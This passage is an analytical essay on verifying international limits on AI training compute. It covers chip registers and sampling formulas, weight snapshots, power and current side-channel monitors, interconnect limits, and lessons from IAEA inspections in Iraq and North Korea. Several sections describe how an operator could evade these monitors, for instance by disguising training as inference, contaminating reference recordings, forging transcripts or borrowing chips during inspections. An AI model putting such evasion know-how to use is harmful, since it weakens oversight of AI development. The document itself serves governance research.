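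Two terms in the formula, peak speed and utilisation, are open to dispute. Peak speed depends on how precisely the chip stores its numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so if an agreement did not specify the format, interpretations of its limit could differ by a factor of two. Utilisation is even easier to dispute, because it varies from job to job and the operator knows it best. Meta reported utilisation of roughly 38 to 43 per cent when it trained its Llama 3.1 model on up to 16,000 H100s. A government that declared 30 per cent when the true figure was 40 would be hiding a quarter of its computing.

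One way to cross-check the hardware sum is to calculate the compute from the model. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a fragment of text) the model learns from, with two used to produce a prediction and four to work out the correction. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the hardware sum for the same run were twice as large, somebody would have to explain the difference. Energy use is another check, which Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, think could catch large violations but perhaps not small ones. If each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, a run of 10^26 FLOP uses nearly 100 gigawatt-hours.

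Even good cross-checks would leave the problem seen at Rokkasho. At the rates above, 100,000 chips perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. An error of 1 per cent in that total could hide a dozen runs of 10^24 FLOP, and probably no one could estimate a foreign data centre's utilisation to within 1 per cent. Operations, like plutonium in solution, can only be measured approximately, but chips can be counted one by one like fuel assemblies, and an honest count should balance exactly. This is a strong reason to begin with the chips and treat what they have computed as a separate problem.

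### What belongs in the total

Until a few years ago, nearly all of a model's training compute went into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text. A limit on pre-training alone would now miss a good deal of training compute. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, focused on pre-training but expected that an agreement might later have to cover what happens after pre-training.

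Reinforcement learning is the hardest part of training to cover in a definition. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which is the same kind of work for a chip as answering a customer's question. A definition that covered only the steps in which the model's parameters change would leave out most of that work, so it also has to count the computing used to produce the attempts, including failed ones.

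Synthetic data is training material written by another model. Suppose a developer spends 10^25 FLOP generating worked solutions to mathematics problems, then uses 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train a new model on them. If only the training counts, the new model is legal under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, although most of the compute behind it is left out. Counting the generation compute closes that gap, but ten models may learn from the same data, so the rule must also specify how much of that compute counts toward each. The safest rule is to count all of it toward every model. This counts the same compute more than once, but the limit exists to restrain what a single model can do, and each of the ten benefited from all of the data.

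Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually for a particular purpose and usually with little compute. If the count restarted at zero each time, a developer could stay under the limit indefinitely by calling each new round of training a fine-tune. The total therefore has to carry over to any model derived from the original. But some models already on the market are over the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Under a strict cumulative rule, any fine-tuning of either model would be illegal, so an agreement would need a separate allowance for fine-tuning models that existed before it.

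The preamble to the EU's AI Act already takes a broad view of training compute, counting pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning together. This works tolerably for a duty to notify, because a developer in doubt can send the notice. The exact wording would matter much more in a ban between rivals.

It is easy to write a limit that covers runs split across sites, since the threshold can apply to the model wherever its training happens, but applying it in practice is much harder. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out one large run together, so inspectors can't ignore a data centre just because it is too small to break the limit alone.

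Limiting hardware directly would avoid much of this accounting. Wasil and colleagues consider rules on how much computing capacity a data centre may have, or how fast its connections may be. Inspectors could check a ceiling on capacity by counting chips, without having to determine whether the chips were doing reinforcement learning or generating data. But the ceiling would also restrict hospitals and banks that want to run existing models, which is a large drawback to accept for simpler inspections.

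### Why a fixed threshold loosens

A given amount of training compute can train a more capable model each year, because developers keep finding better methods and better data, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium are as useful to a bomb-maker today as in 2001. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of 2.8 a year. Dario Amodei, the head of the developer Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the gain was by then about fourfold a year.

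Both figures are uncertain. In late 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the individual improvements in small experiments. Together with others taken from the literature, these improvements explained a gain of less than 100-fold, while earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over the same eleven years. They traced most of the rest to a change in model design whose benefit grows with the size of the run. If they are right, smaller runs have gained less than the headline rates suggest. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a low threshold, although a run of 10^24 FLOP is far larger than those experiments.

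Even the slower rate would quickly weaken a limit. At fourfold a year, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 with a legal run of 10^24 FLOP one year later, and after two years a run of that size could do what takes 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP today. To hold capability steady, the threshold would have to fall to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP in two years. It would reach 10^22, which is only the monitoring level in the draft, in a little over three years, or nearly four and a half at Epoch's rate.

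Lowering the threshold on a schedule is the obvious remedy, though it brings more and smaller sites under inspection every year. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, so that the threshold would lose its effect more slowly. This follows from their aim, but it would make the verification body's job much harder, because a better algorithm can be small enough to send by email. They set the initial threshold low because, they argue, nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. An agreement without their research restrictions would need at least to set a date on which the threshold falls unless the parties decide otherwise. If every reduction needed new consent, the side ahead on algorithms would have a good reason to withhold it.

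### A register of chips

A chip inventory begins with a declaration in which each government lists every AI chip on its territory, with the model, serial number, owner, and the building and cabinet where it sits. Before that, the parties have to agree which chips count. They could set a minimum speed that excludes the processors in laptops and games consoles, but they would have to raise it as ordinary chips got faster.

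Scher and Thiergart propose making an initial list of chips, either from owners' reports and physical inspection or by monitoring chip factories, and then making sure the listed chips stay where they are. Inspectors could begin almost immediately with existing technology if governments let them in. MIRI's *Summary* of their work describes visits to count chips, check them for tampering and set up cameras.

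Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips, which come from few factories, to tracking data centres, which can split a training run between them or stay hidden. This works least well for chips that left the factories before anyone kept a register. For new chips, the record can start at the factory, where inspectors compare the number of working chips with the materials going in and record each serial number. The firm that builds the chips into servers then confirms receipt, as does the data centre.

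From then on the material balance works as it does for fuel assemblies. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips in January. During the year it receives 30,000, exports 5,000 and scraps 2,000, so it should have 123,000. If a full count finds 122,400, then 600 are missing, and measurement error can't explain the gap. The IAEA also matches each shipment one party reports against the receipt another reports, and sends states the results twice a year. Matching chip shipments in the same way would show whether any chips went missing on a particular journey. Customs records could support this, though Wasil and colleagues note that a country can avoid them by making its own chips or using older ones.

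Claims that chips have been scrapped deserve particular suspicion. The IAEA warns that operators can adjust a nuclear material balance to any figure by inventing discards and losses. Chips fail often enough to make similar claims believable. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1, Meta recorded 148 interruptions caused by faulty processors in a cluster of about 16,000. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have around 6,000 such faults a year. Repair fixes many of them, but a claim to have thrown away a thousand chips would still seem ordinary. An effective remedy is for the owner to keep every dead chip until an inspector has checked its serial number and watched its destruction.

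A serial number reliably identifies a chip only if it is securely tied to that chip. Someone can copy a printed number onto a dummy, and a number reported by the data centre's own software proves little if the host controls the software. A better identifier is a secret cryptographic key inside the chip, which lets it answer a challenge that no other chip can. The same key would allow a rough remote check of the chip's location. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This can show that a chip registered in Texas isn't in Shanghai, but it can't identify the building. Scher and Thiergart caution that a capable state might extract the key, which could then let another device answer in the chip's place.

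Seals and cameras would suit data centres less well than nuclear fuel stores. A reactor core can stay sealed for 18 months, but technicians open server cabinets all the time to replace parts, so a broken seal would soon be useless to inspectors as a sign of tampering. Cameras at the doors and loading bays seem more promising, with seals used only for spare chips in storage.

### How many chips to check

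Nobody will examine 100,000 chips one at a time if a sample will do. Let N be the number of declared chips, d the number that are missing, and n the number that inspectors choose at random and go to look at. The chance that the first one is in its place is (N − d)/N. If it is, the chance for the next is (N − d − 1)/(N − 1), and so on for n checks. Multiplied together, these fractions give the chance that the inspectors find nothing wrong, which is C(N − d, n)/C(N, n), where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from N. The probability of detecting at least one missing chip is therefore

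1 − C(N − d, n)/C(N, n)

For planning there is a simpler version. Each missing chip has a chance of about 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample, so all d of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Set that equal to β, the risk of failure that the inspectors will accept, and solve for n:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

The IAEA uses this formula to decide how many containers to measure. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the formula requires at most three more measurements than the exact method in any case that matters for safeguards.

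To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting that chips are missing from a declared stock of 100,000, inspectors need about 300 checks if 1,000 chips are missing. If only 100 are missing, they need about 2,950 checks, roughly ten times as many.

Someone has to decide how many missing chips matter, and the compute threshold serves as the equivalent of the significant quantity. On the earlier assumptions, a violator with a year needs about 7,900 chips to reach 10^26 FLOP, and about 80 to reach 10^24. Inspectors would have to check fewer than 40 chips to catch the removal of 7,900, but about 3,700 to catch the removal of 80. If a pair of inspectors took ten minutes over each chip, ten pairs could check 3,700 in eight working days. That is a large inspection but not an unreasonable one, and the number of checks seems unlikely to make a compute agreement fail.

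The IAEA doesn't always aim for a chance of detection as high as 95 per cent. Its standard levels are 20, 50 and 90 per cent. Lower levels can be reasonable because repeated visits raise the overall chance of detection. If each of four independent visits a year has a 50 per cent chance of finding a gap, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one of them will find it. With 100 chips missing, each visit would take about 700 checks, and the inspectors would probably learn of the loss months sooner than they would from a single large annual count.

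This assumes that the inspectors choose the sample at random from the whole country's list, and that the host can't guess it in advance. It also assumes that the host doesn't bring missing chips back for the inspection. The IAEA lists borrowing as a known trick, in which an operator brings in material from another plant for the duration of the visit. Chips are much easier to move than plutonium, so inspectors would have to visit several sites at once, or stop all movements before announcing which chips they want to see.

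Another assumption is that a check always gives the right answer. If a good dummy fooled the inspectors one time in five, they would need a quarter more checks, about 3,700 instead of 2,950. If it fooled them every time, no sample would be large enough.

The standard method also treats all items as equal. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when containers hold different amounts and the operator empties as few of them as possible. Chips differ far more than fuel containers do. For example, 250 new chips might have as much computing power as 1,000 older ones, so a violator would take the new ones. Inspectors can deal with this by grouping the listed chips by model, sampling each group separately, and doing most of their checks on the fastest models. Sampling cannot detect chips that were left off the list.

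Ordinary mistakes also complicate sampling. If clerks entered one serial number in a thousand wrongly, a list of 100,000 chips would contain 100 bad entries, and a sample of 2,950 would turn up about three of them. The same sample would also turn up about three discrepancies if a government had secretly removed 100 chips. The formula gives the chance of finding a discrepancy, whatever its cause. The IAEA draws a follow-up sample when it finds defects. A chip inspectorate would have to do the same, and trace each wrong entry until it found either the chip or a good reason to think that somebody had taken it.

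## Checking what declared chips have computed

An inspector who finds a chip at its declared location can't tell by looking at it whether it spent the past month training a forbidden model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather, because all of these workloads run on the same hardware and leave it looking the same. Even a complete and accurate register of chips therefore shows only how much computing a country could have done, not what it did. By contrast, an inspector who finds a missile at its declared location has learned most of what matters, because only one use of a missile is a concern.

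Inspectors have to establish that the declared work took place and followed the rules, and that the chips did no other work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate goals, because a cheat needs to defeat only the weaker check. A developer could truthfully report a legal training run on half its chips and say nothing about the other half. To rule that out, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that operators account for every workload and show that the total adds up to the capacity of their data centres.

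### Snapshots of the model

Much of the later work builds on Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. During training, the chips' memory always holds the latest version of the model's parameters, so a copy of that memory from a random moment is evidence of what the chips were doing. The scheme works like this:

1. At random moments, on average once every ten days in Shavit's example, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and copies the piece of the model in its memory. The copy goes into the developer's own storage. The chip keeps a hash, a short code that practically no other data would produce.
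2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, which includes the data in the order the model saw it, the settings, the random starting point, and full copies of the model from along the way.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from the register. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer produces the matching copy and the transcript of the run that it came from.
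5. Inspectors test the transcript by repeating short segments of the training. They start from one saved copy of the model, feed it the recorded data for a fixed number of steps, and compare the result with the next saved copy.

Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original. The repeated run also never matches exactly, because small variations in the hardware add up, so inspectors have to accept any result within an agreed distance of the original.

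For large runs, the number of inspections is manageable. Suppose that a violator owns 100,000 chips and uses some of them for a year-long run. Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds incriminating evidence. This is the share of chips in the run, multiplied by the chance that a chip has taken at least one snapshot in the past month, which is 1 − e^(−3), or 95 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching the run, inspectors must check

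n = log(0.1) ÷ log(1 − q)

chips over the year. Shavit assumes that chips work at full speed, which is the cautious choice because the violator then needs fewer of them. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 3,200 chips, and inspectors would find it with about 75 checks. A run of 10^24 would need only 32 chips, and finding it would take about 7,600 checks. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could catch runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, among ten million chips. The IAEA had about 280 inspectors in 2021.

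These figures make the inspectors' task look slightly easier than it is. Snapshots from the early part of an illegal run look legal because the model hasn't passed the limit yet, so the 90 per cent applies only to runs that reach twice the limit. To have the same chance of catching a run that just reaches the limit, inspectors have to search for runs of half the limit, which roughly doubles the work.

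The bigger problem is that the scheme relies on the chip's firmware. Shavit accepts that a government with unlimited physical access to a chip could probably defeat its protections, and hopes that inspectors would see the damage afterwards. Many chips already on the market lack the necessary security features. Firmware also can't reliably distinguish model training from, say, climate modelling, so some chips would have to stay outside the scheme and its guarantee.

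A developer might also forge the transcript. It knows the true history of the run, and may be willing to use more computing power on the forgery than it used on the training. One defence is to make the developer file a hash of its data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know what the snapshots will contain. Another is to generate the model's starting point from an agreed source of random numbers, so that the developer can't pass off one long run as several short ones. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested defences of this kind and caught every attack then known from earlier research. That is encouraging, but the tests didn't cover attacks that a government might develop and keep secret.

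Filing the data in advance is hard with reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of it during training. Shavit left this problem unsolved in 2023, and it matters far more now that developers spend so much computing on reinforcement learning. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting forged data and code as an open problem. The snapshot scheme is carefully designed, but an inspectorate could not order its use today.

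### Repeating the declared work

Inspectors can repeat segments of a training run without any snapshots if the developer has kept a transcript of it. They would use a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides accept. The inspecting side supplies and guards the machines, while the developer controls what leaves the room so that its model stays secret. The inspectors receive a pass or a fail for each segment, and a series of passes is good evidence that the declared data and settings produced the declared result. Inspectors can also check a model in use by repeating a sample of its answers.

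The method works even if the developer's chips can't be trusted, but only if the trusted cluster gives accurate results. That is harder to ensure if the two countries use different hardware. American inspectors who want to repeat a run from a Chinese data centre could use the same Chinese chips, which they may suspect of having hidden functions, or ask the developer to convert its code for chips they trust. Simulating the Chinese chip in software would avoid both problems, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this could take around 10,000 times as much computing.

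Re-running parts of a training run is an established research technique, but Baker and colleagues still listed a cluster that two rival governments could trust among the things to be built. Even if the technique works well, it can't reveal anything a developer left out of its declaration.

### What a power meter can establish

A sensor outside the chip can help inspectors detect undeclared work, because the operator's software doesn't control its readings. Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the power supply should show how much computing the chip has done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) worked out how much an inspector could learn from such a meter, using measurements from the A100, an Nvidia chip at least two generations old.

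It is difficult to work out how many operations a chip has performed from the energy it used, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Measured values ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, so the same energy use could correspond to very different amounts of computation.

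Hidden work must still use little enough energy to pass as part of the declared work's consumption, and it must fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. An operator that declares more work can attribute more energy to it but has less time left for hidden work. By this calculation, a cheating operator can hide the most by declaring work that fills 42 per cent of the chip's capacity. If the hidden work uses a number format that the chip handles twice as fast, the remaining 58 per cent can fit hidden operations equal to 116 per cent of the chip's normal capacity.

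That is an upper bound, since it assumes everything favours the cheat at once. But Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that still hid at least 41 per cent. An inspector with only a power meter has very little protection against a determined operator.

The bound falls to 5.9 per cent if the inspector can also repeat the declared work under the conditions in which it ran, and if other restrictions apply. In a year, 100,000 chips running at 10^15 operations a second could perform 3.2 × 10^27 operations, and 5.9 per cent of that is 1.9 × 10^26. If the result held at that scale, the unexplained part could contain nearly two training runs of 10^26 FLOP, or 190 of 10^24. Power accounting might therefore support a high limit on training compute one day, but probably not a low one.

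### Recognising a workload

An inspector can learn more from a detailed recording of a chip's current than from the total energy it used. Training regularly updates the model's parameters, while inference (answering users' questions) never does. Each update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the current drops briefly, and a fast sensor can detect the drop.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, distinguished between training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

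They then made 680 more recordings in which they disguised training as inference in four different ways, and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of the recordings for three of the disguises but only 48 to 88 per cent for the hardest one, until an additional test for the dip raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so the method would hold a cheat back somewhat even when it missed the violation.

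The chip's own performance counters are a cheaper source of data and need no new equipment. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used them to classify workloads with 98 per cent accuracy across nine types of chip, though detection fell to 43 per cent against the hardest disguise to detect. The operator's software delivers the readings and could replay old ones, so counters are better suited to a regulator checking a mostly honest company than to one government checking another.

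According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), some classifiers using data about whole clusters have also identified training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but accuracy falls when developers divide a run among several computing providers.

Even an accurate classifier may not be enough, because it separates training from inference but doesn't separate legal training from illegal training. Baker and colleagues count it only as a supplement to other methods for much the same reason. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because most of its computing goes into producing attempts, so a classifier could correctly label most of the work in a forbidden run as inference.

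Inspectors can check whether a chip is doing what its operator declared, rather than whether it is training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the supply current of an H200 while it was idle, while it read prompts and while it generated text, and built a monitor that raises an alarm when the current doesn't match any of these states. Although the monitor was built without examples of training, over a day of testing it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

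The chip was idle for all but half an hour of those 8.8 hours, which makes the false alarm rate less impressive. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The experiment also used one chip and a model of only 168 million parameters. An alarm shows only that the chip's activity didn't match what was declared. The cause could be training, a weather forecast or an error in the declaration.

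More worryingly, Kimpson also found that if an operator slips some training into the original recordings, the monitor can miss hidden training without raising an alarm. Leaving a type of legal work out of the recordings is easier to notice because it usually causes constant alarms. Inspectors who installed the sensors and simply waited for alarms could therefore learn nothing for years. They have to watch while the recordings are made, spread them over several days, and regularly run some known training to check that the alarm still works.

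### Limits on connections

Scher and Thiergart distinguish between chips that inspectors have classified as doing something other than a large training run and chips that are incapable of joining one. They suggest dividing a data centre into small pods of chips, with only slow connections between them.

The method relies on the fact that training requires pods to send far more data than inference does. Suppose that each pod trains its own copy of a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Llama 3.1, and that the pods share their corrections after every step. At two bytes per parameter, each exchange involves 810 gigabytes, which takes 1.8 hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. The exchanges in a run of 100,000 steps would take 20 years. But a pod that generates 100,000 tokens of text a second sends less than half a megabyte a second, well under 1 per cent of the connection's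 capacity.

Inspectors receive a wiring plan and access to the cables, and they can put seals on the network equipment. They have to be sure that nobody has added another cable, but they don't have to trust the chips. Each pod must also be too small to break the limit alone. A pod of 64 chips would take about 15 months to reach 10^24 FLOP.

This seems one of the more practical ideas, since slow connections already exist. But its effectiveness depends on how developers train their models. A method that shared corrections hundreds of times less often would cut those 20 years to weeks, and developers have legitimate commercial reasons to want one. The limit would also do little to restrict reinforcement learning, because a pod can generate attempts and send them over a slow connection as text.

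Inspectors could also record the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared workloads account for that traffic. Inspectors would hold only the hashes until they had a question. They would need taps much deeper inside the machines to see what passes between individual chips. Baker and colleagues think the strongest version would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips. Taps are also useless on encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the key.

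### Reports from the chip, and chips with no power

The most detailed evidence would come from the chip itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would also use their secret identifying key to sign measurements of their own activity. A chip could even issue a certificate for each workload, recording which code and data produced which model. Developers have already released a limited version of such certificates.

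This method depends entirely on the hardware reporting accurately. If it does, the method is better than any external sensor, because nobody has to infer the work from its side effects. But Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind, and designers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million chips would cost about $120 billion. The United States would also have to trust chips from Chinese designers, and China would have to trust Nvidia's, but neither seems likely soon.

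An operator can also switch chips off. Inspectors watch technicians disconnect the power, seal the connection and return at intervals to check the seal. An intact seal proves that the chips computed nothing between visits, and inspectors need to assume nothing about the chips except their identity. The power must be disconnected because idle chips still draw some. The A100s that Kimpson and colleagues measured drew between 63 and 96 watts with no work to do, so a low meter reading does not show that a chip is disconnected.

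While chips are switched off, their owner gets no use from expensive hardware that is quickly going out of date. Switching off is therefore a poor way to monitor a whole industry, but it would work well for spare chips, or for a disputed site while the two governments argue about it.

### Why several layers

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers. One relies on security features inside the chips, another uses taps on the network, and a third combines sensors such as power meters with re-running computations. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and the parties' own intelligence services. Baker and colleagues think each layer, if fully developed, could verify an agreement by itself.

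Using several layers of checks helps because they would fail in different ways. A flaw in a chip's firmware doesn't affect a meter on the cable, and an engineer who loses her nerve in an interview may reveal a scheme that has gone undetected by both. The layers can also strengthen each other. A government would need designers or technicians to tamper with thousands of chips, and each of them is a potential witness. Large AI models also involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models.

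The benefit depends on how independent the layers are. If three layers each have a 50 per cent chance of missing a violation, and they fail independently, all three will miss it one time in eight. If they share a weakness, the chance that all three miss it could be close to 50 per cent. For example, both layers of external devices would need trusted chips to analyse their data. A host that turned inspectors away would also disable most of the technical methods and the interviews at once. The list of six layers is therefore more useful as a research plan than as a measure of the protection an agreement would have.

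The layers that depend on people could start soonest because they need no new equipment, but they are also the hardest to quantify. A small group of loyal staff under close surveillance may reveal nothing, and such groups could shrink as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

### Could it be ready in a few years?

Ben Harack and colleagues concluded in a 2025 report on verifying international AI agreements that rules on data centres could be verifiable within a few years, given serious effort. Progress since then gives this some support. Much of the earlier discussion was theoretical, but in 2026 researchers measured real chips, published detection rates and tested some ways of disguising computations.

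But the effort has hardly been serious by the standards of arms control. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025. The two H200 experiments each monitored a single chip on a bench, with nobody trying to sabotage the sensor. A treaty might require manufacturing and installing millions of sensors, one for every chip, after expert attackers have spent time trying to break the design. Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get around the technical layers until this work is much further along.

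Changes in training methods are a harder problem than the equipment, because more funding won't stop them. Reinforcement learning has already weakened the distinction between training and inference, and methods that need less communication would make limits on connections less effective. A monitor that compares chips with their declared work needs new recordings whenever that work changes. Gains in efficiency would also push the threshold down towards smaller runs, which are harder to detect.

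Harack and colleagues' conclusion seems reasonable for a high limit, around 10^26 FLOP, at sites that both sides already know about. A run of that size occupies thousands of chips for a year or a whole large site for a month, so inspectors would have several chances to notice it, even with imperfect tools. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, their timeline of a few years looks optimistic.

### One declared run

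Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP, developers must declare any run above 10^22 FLOP, and a company wants to train a model with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. It tells the verification body that the run will take 6 × 10^23 FLOP on 1,000 chips, which it lists by serial number. It also files a hash of the data and settings, and takes its random starting point from an agreed source, so it can't secretly begin from a model whose earlier training already used some of the limit. The expert team checks the arithmetic. Six operations per parameter per token come to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, as declared, and at 40 per cent of full speed the chips should finish in a little over 17 days.

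Before the run, two inspectors visit the site. They match the serial numbers, check the seals on the power sensors and watch the operator make reference recordings of the declared work. The chips are ordinary and keep no snapshots, so the team will have to rely on the sensors and on repeating part of the run.

When training ends, the company hands over its transcript, which divides the run into 500 segments. The team picks ten at random and repeats them on a trusted cluster of 64 chips. This takes five to six days, and all ten results match the transcript. If a quarter of the transcript were false, a sample of ten would have had a 94 per cent chance of including at least one false segment.

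But the sensors show that the chips were busy for 20 days. The company explains that faulty chips stopped the run several times, and that it had to repeat the work done since the last saved copy. This is believable, and the maintenance records and separate interviews with two technicians account for all but one day of the difference.

At full speed, 1,000 chips can perform only about 9 × 10^22 operations in a day. The team can therefore report that the declared model stayed below 10^24 FLOP even if all the unexplained work went into it, provided that none of its training took place elsewhere. But at their normal speed the chips could have performed about 3.5 × 10^22 operations in that day, more than three times the level at which a developer must declare a run. So the team also has to report that it can't rule out a second, undeclared run, and list the records that might show whether there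 was one.

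## Searching for what has not been declared

Repeating a training run or metering its power can only check chips that a government has listed. A government could cheat by listing some sites accurately, obeying the limits there, and training the forbidden model somewhere else. Inspectors would correctly report no violations at the listed sites. Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme in much this way in the 1980s, while IAEA inspectors visited the country twice a year.

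### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and declared a handful of facilities at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre south of Baghdad. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) describes them as mainly two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which took up little more than a quarter of the site. Inspectors checked the nuclear material in these facilities and did not enter the other buildings. Every part of the weapons programme began at Tuwaitha, according to a training transcript from PNNL, an American government laboratory. In November 1991 a British minister told Parliament that the IAEA's reports had not indicated any significant diversion of the material it inspected, but that Iraq had circumvented the system (Hansard, 1991).

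The IAEA had a legal right to request a special inspection elsewhere, but had never used it to look for an undeclared site. In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004) blames the assumption, shared by governments at the time, that a country would keep its promise not to build nuclear weapons. Baute ran the IAEA's Iraq office, so he had some interest in spreading the blame, but governments did design the system to check declarations.

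After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to declare everything and gave inspectors far wider access. Iraq's declaration of 27 April 1991 still left out its enrichment plants and the sites where it was developing a weapon, according to an IAEA text reproduced by FAS. When the first inspectors arrived in May, they found that the Iraqis had emptied the bombed buildings and scattered rubble to hide the evidence. But at Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the team noticed an enormous electricity supply and many identical distribution cabinets, which made no sense for such a factory.

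Soon afterwards, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. These turned out to be magnets for calutrons, machines that enrich uranium electromagnetically, a method the United States had abandoned decades earlier. Veterans of the Manhattan Project helped to interpret photographs of the buildings at Tarmiya. Thorne, who led one of the later teams, concluded that inspectors shouldn't dismiss a method because it is obsolete. Likewise, nobody should assume that a government would train a secret model only on the newest chips.

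The second team followed the magnets to a military camp, where guards kept it out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. Guards also stopped the team when it arrived unannounced at another camp, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back gate. Two colleagues drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred loaded vehicles. On 7 July Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and declared almost 400 tonnes of previously unreported uranium.

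### What the IAEA changed

One remedy was environmental sampling. Inspectors wipe a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory looks for microscopic particles and measures their isotopes. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, so a particle with 60 per cent shows that someone has enriched uranium, though perhaps not in that building. Particles can arrive on second-hand equipment, as Iran said in 2003 of its centrifuges. Baute calls the technique one of the most effective in nuclear verification.

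Another was the Additional Protocol of 1997, which a state can accept on top of its ordinary inspections. The state must then declare activities that involve no nuclear material, including fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and describe every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if already at the site for another inspection. Baute argues that with these powers the IAEA would have stopped Iraq from doing most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. This is convincing for Tuwaitha, but less so for Tarmiya, which wasn't on a declared site. The protocol gives inspectors some rights away from declared sites, but they have to know where to go to use them.

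So the agency also began to evaluate each state as a whole. Analysts now check whether everything they know about a country is consistent, including its declarations, inspection results, trade records, scientific papers, satellite images and tips from other governments, as well as checking each plant's accounts. They work out how the country could obtain material for a bomb and look for signs of each route. In the 2010s Russia and several other members objected that this let the agency treat countries differently based on intelligence from their rivals. The objection has some merit, but a system that ignored outside information would repeat the mistake made in Iraq.

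### Declarations that were false, late or never required

North Korea made a different mistake from Iraq's. It let inspectors take samples at the plant where it had separated plutonium, and the samples exposed the false declaration described earlier. Plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows the plutonium's age. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is

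2^(t/14.3) − 1

or about 5 per cent after one year and 16 per cent after three. The samples pointed to work in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and North Korea had admitted only to 1990. This was a fine piece of detection, but without access to the waste sites it could not reveal how much plutonium North Korea had made.

Training an AI model leaves no comparable residue. A chip's working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and the owner can wipe the storage. The most durable trace is probably the model itself, which a government can keep secret.

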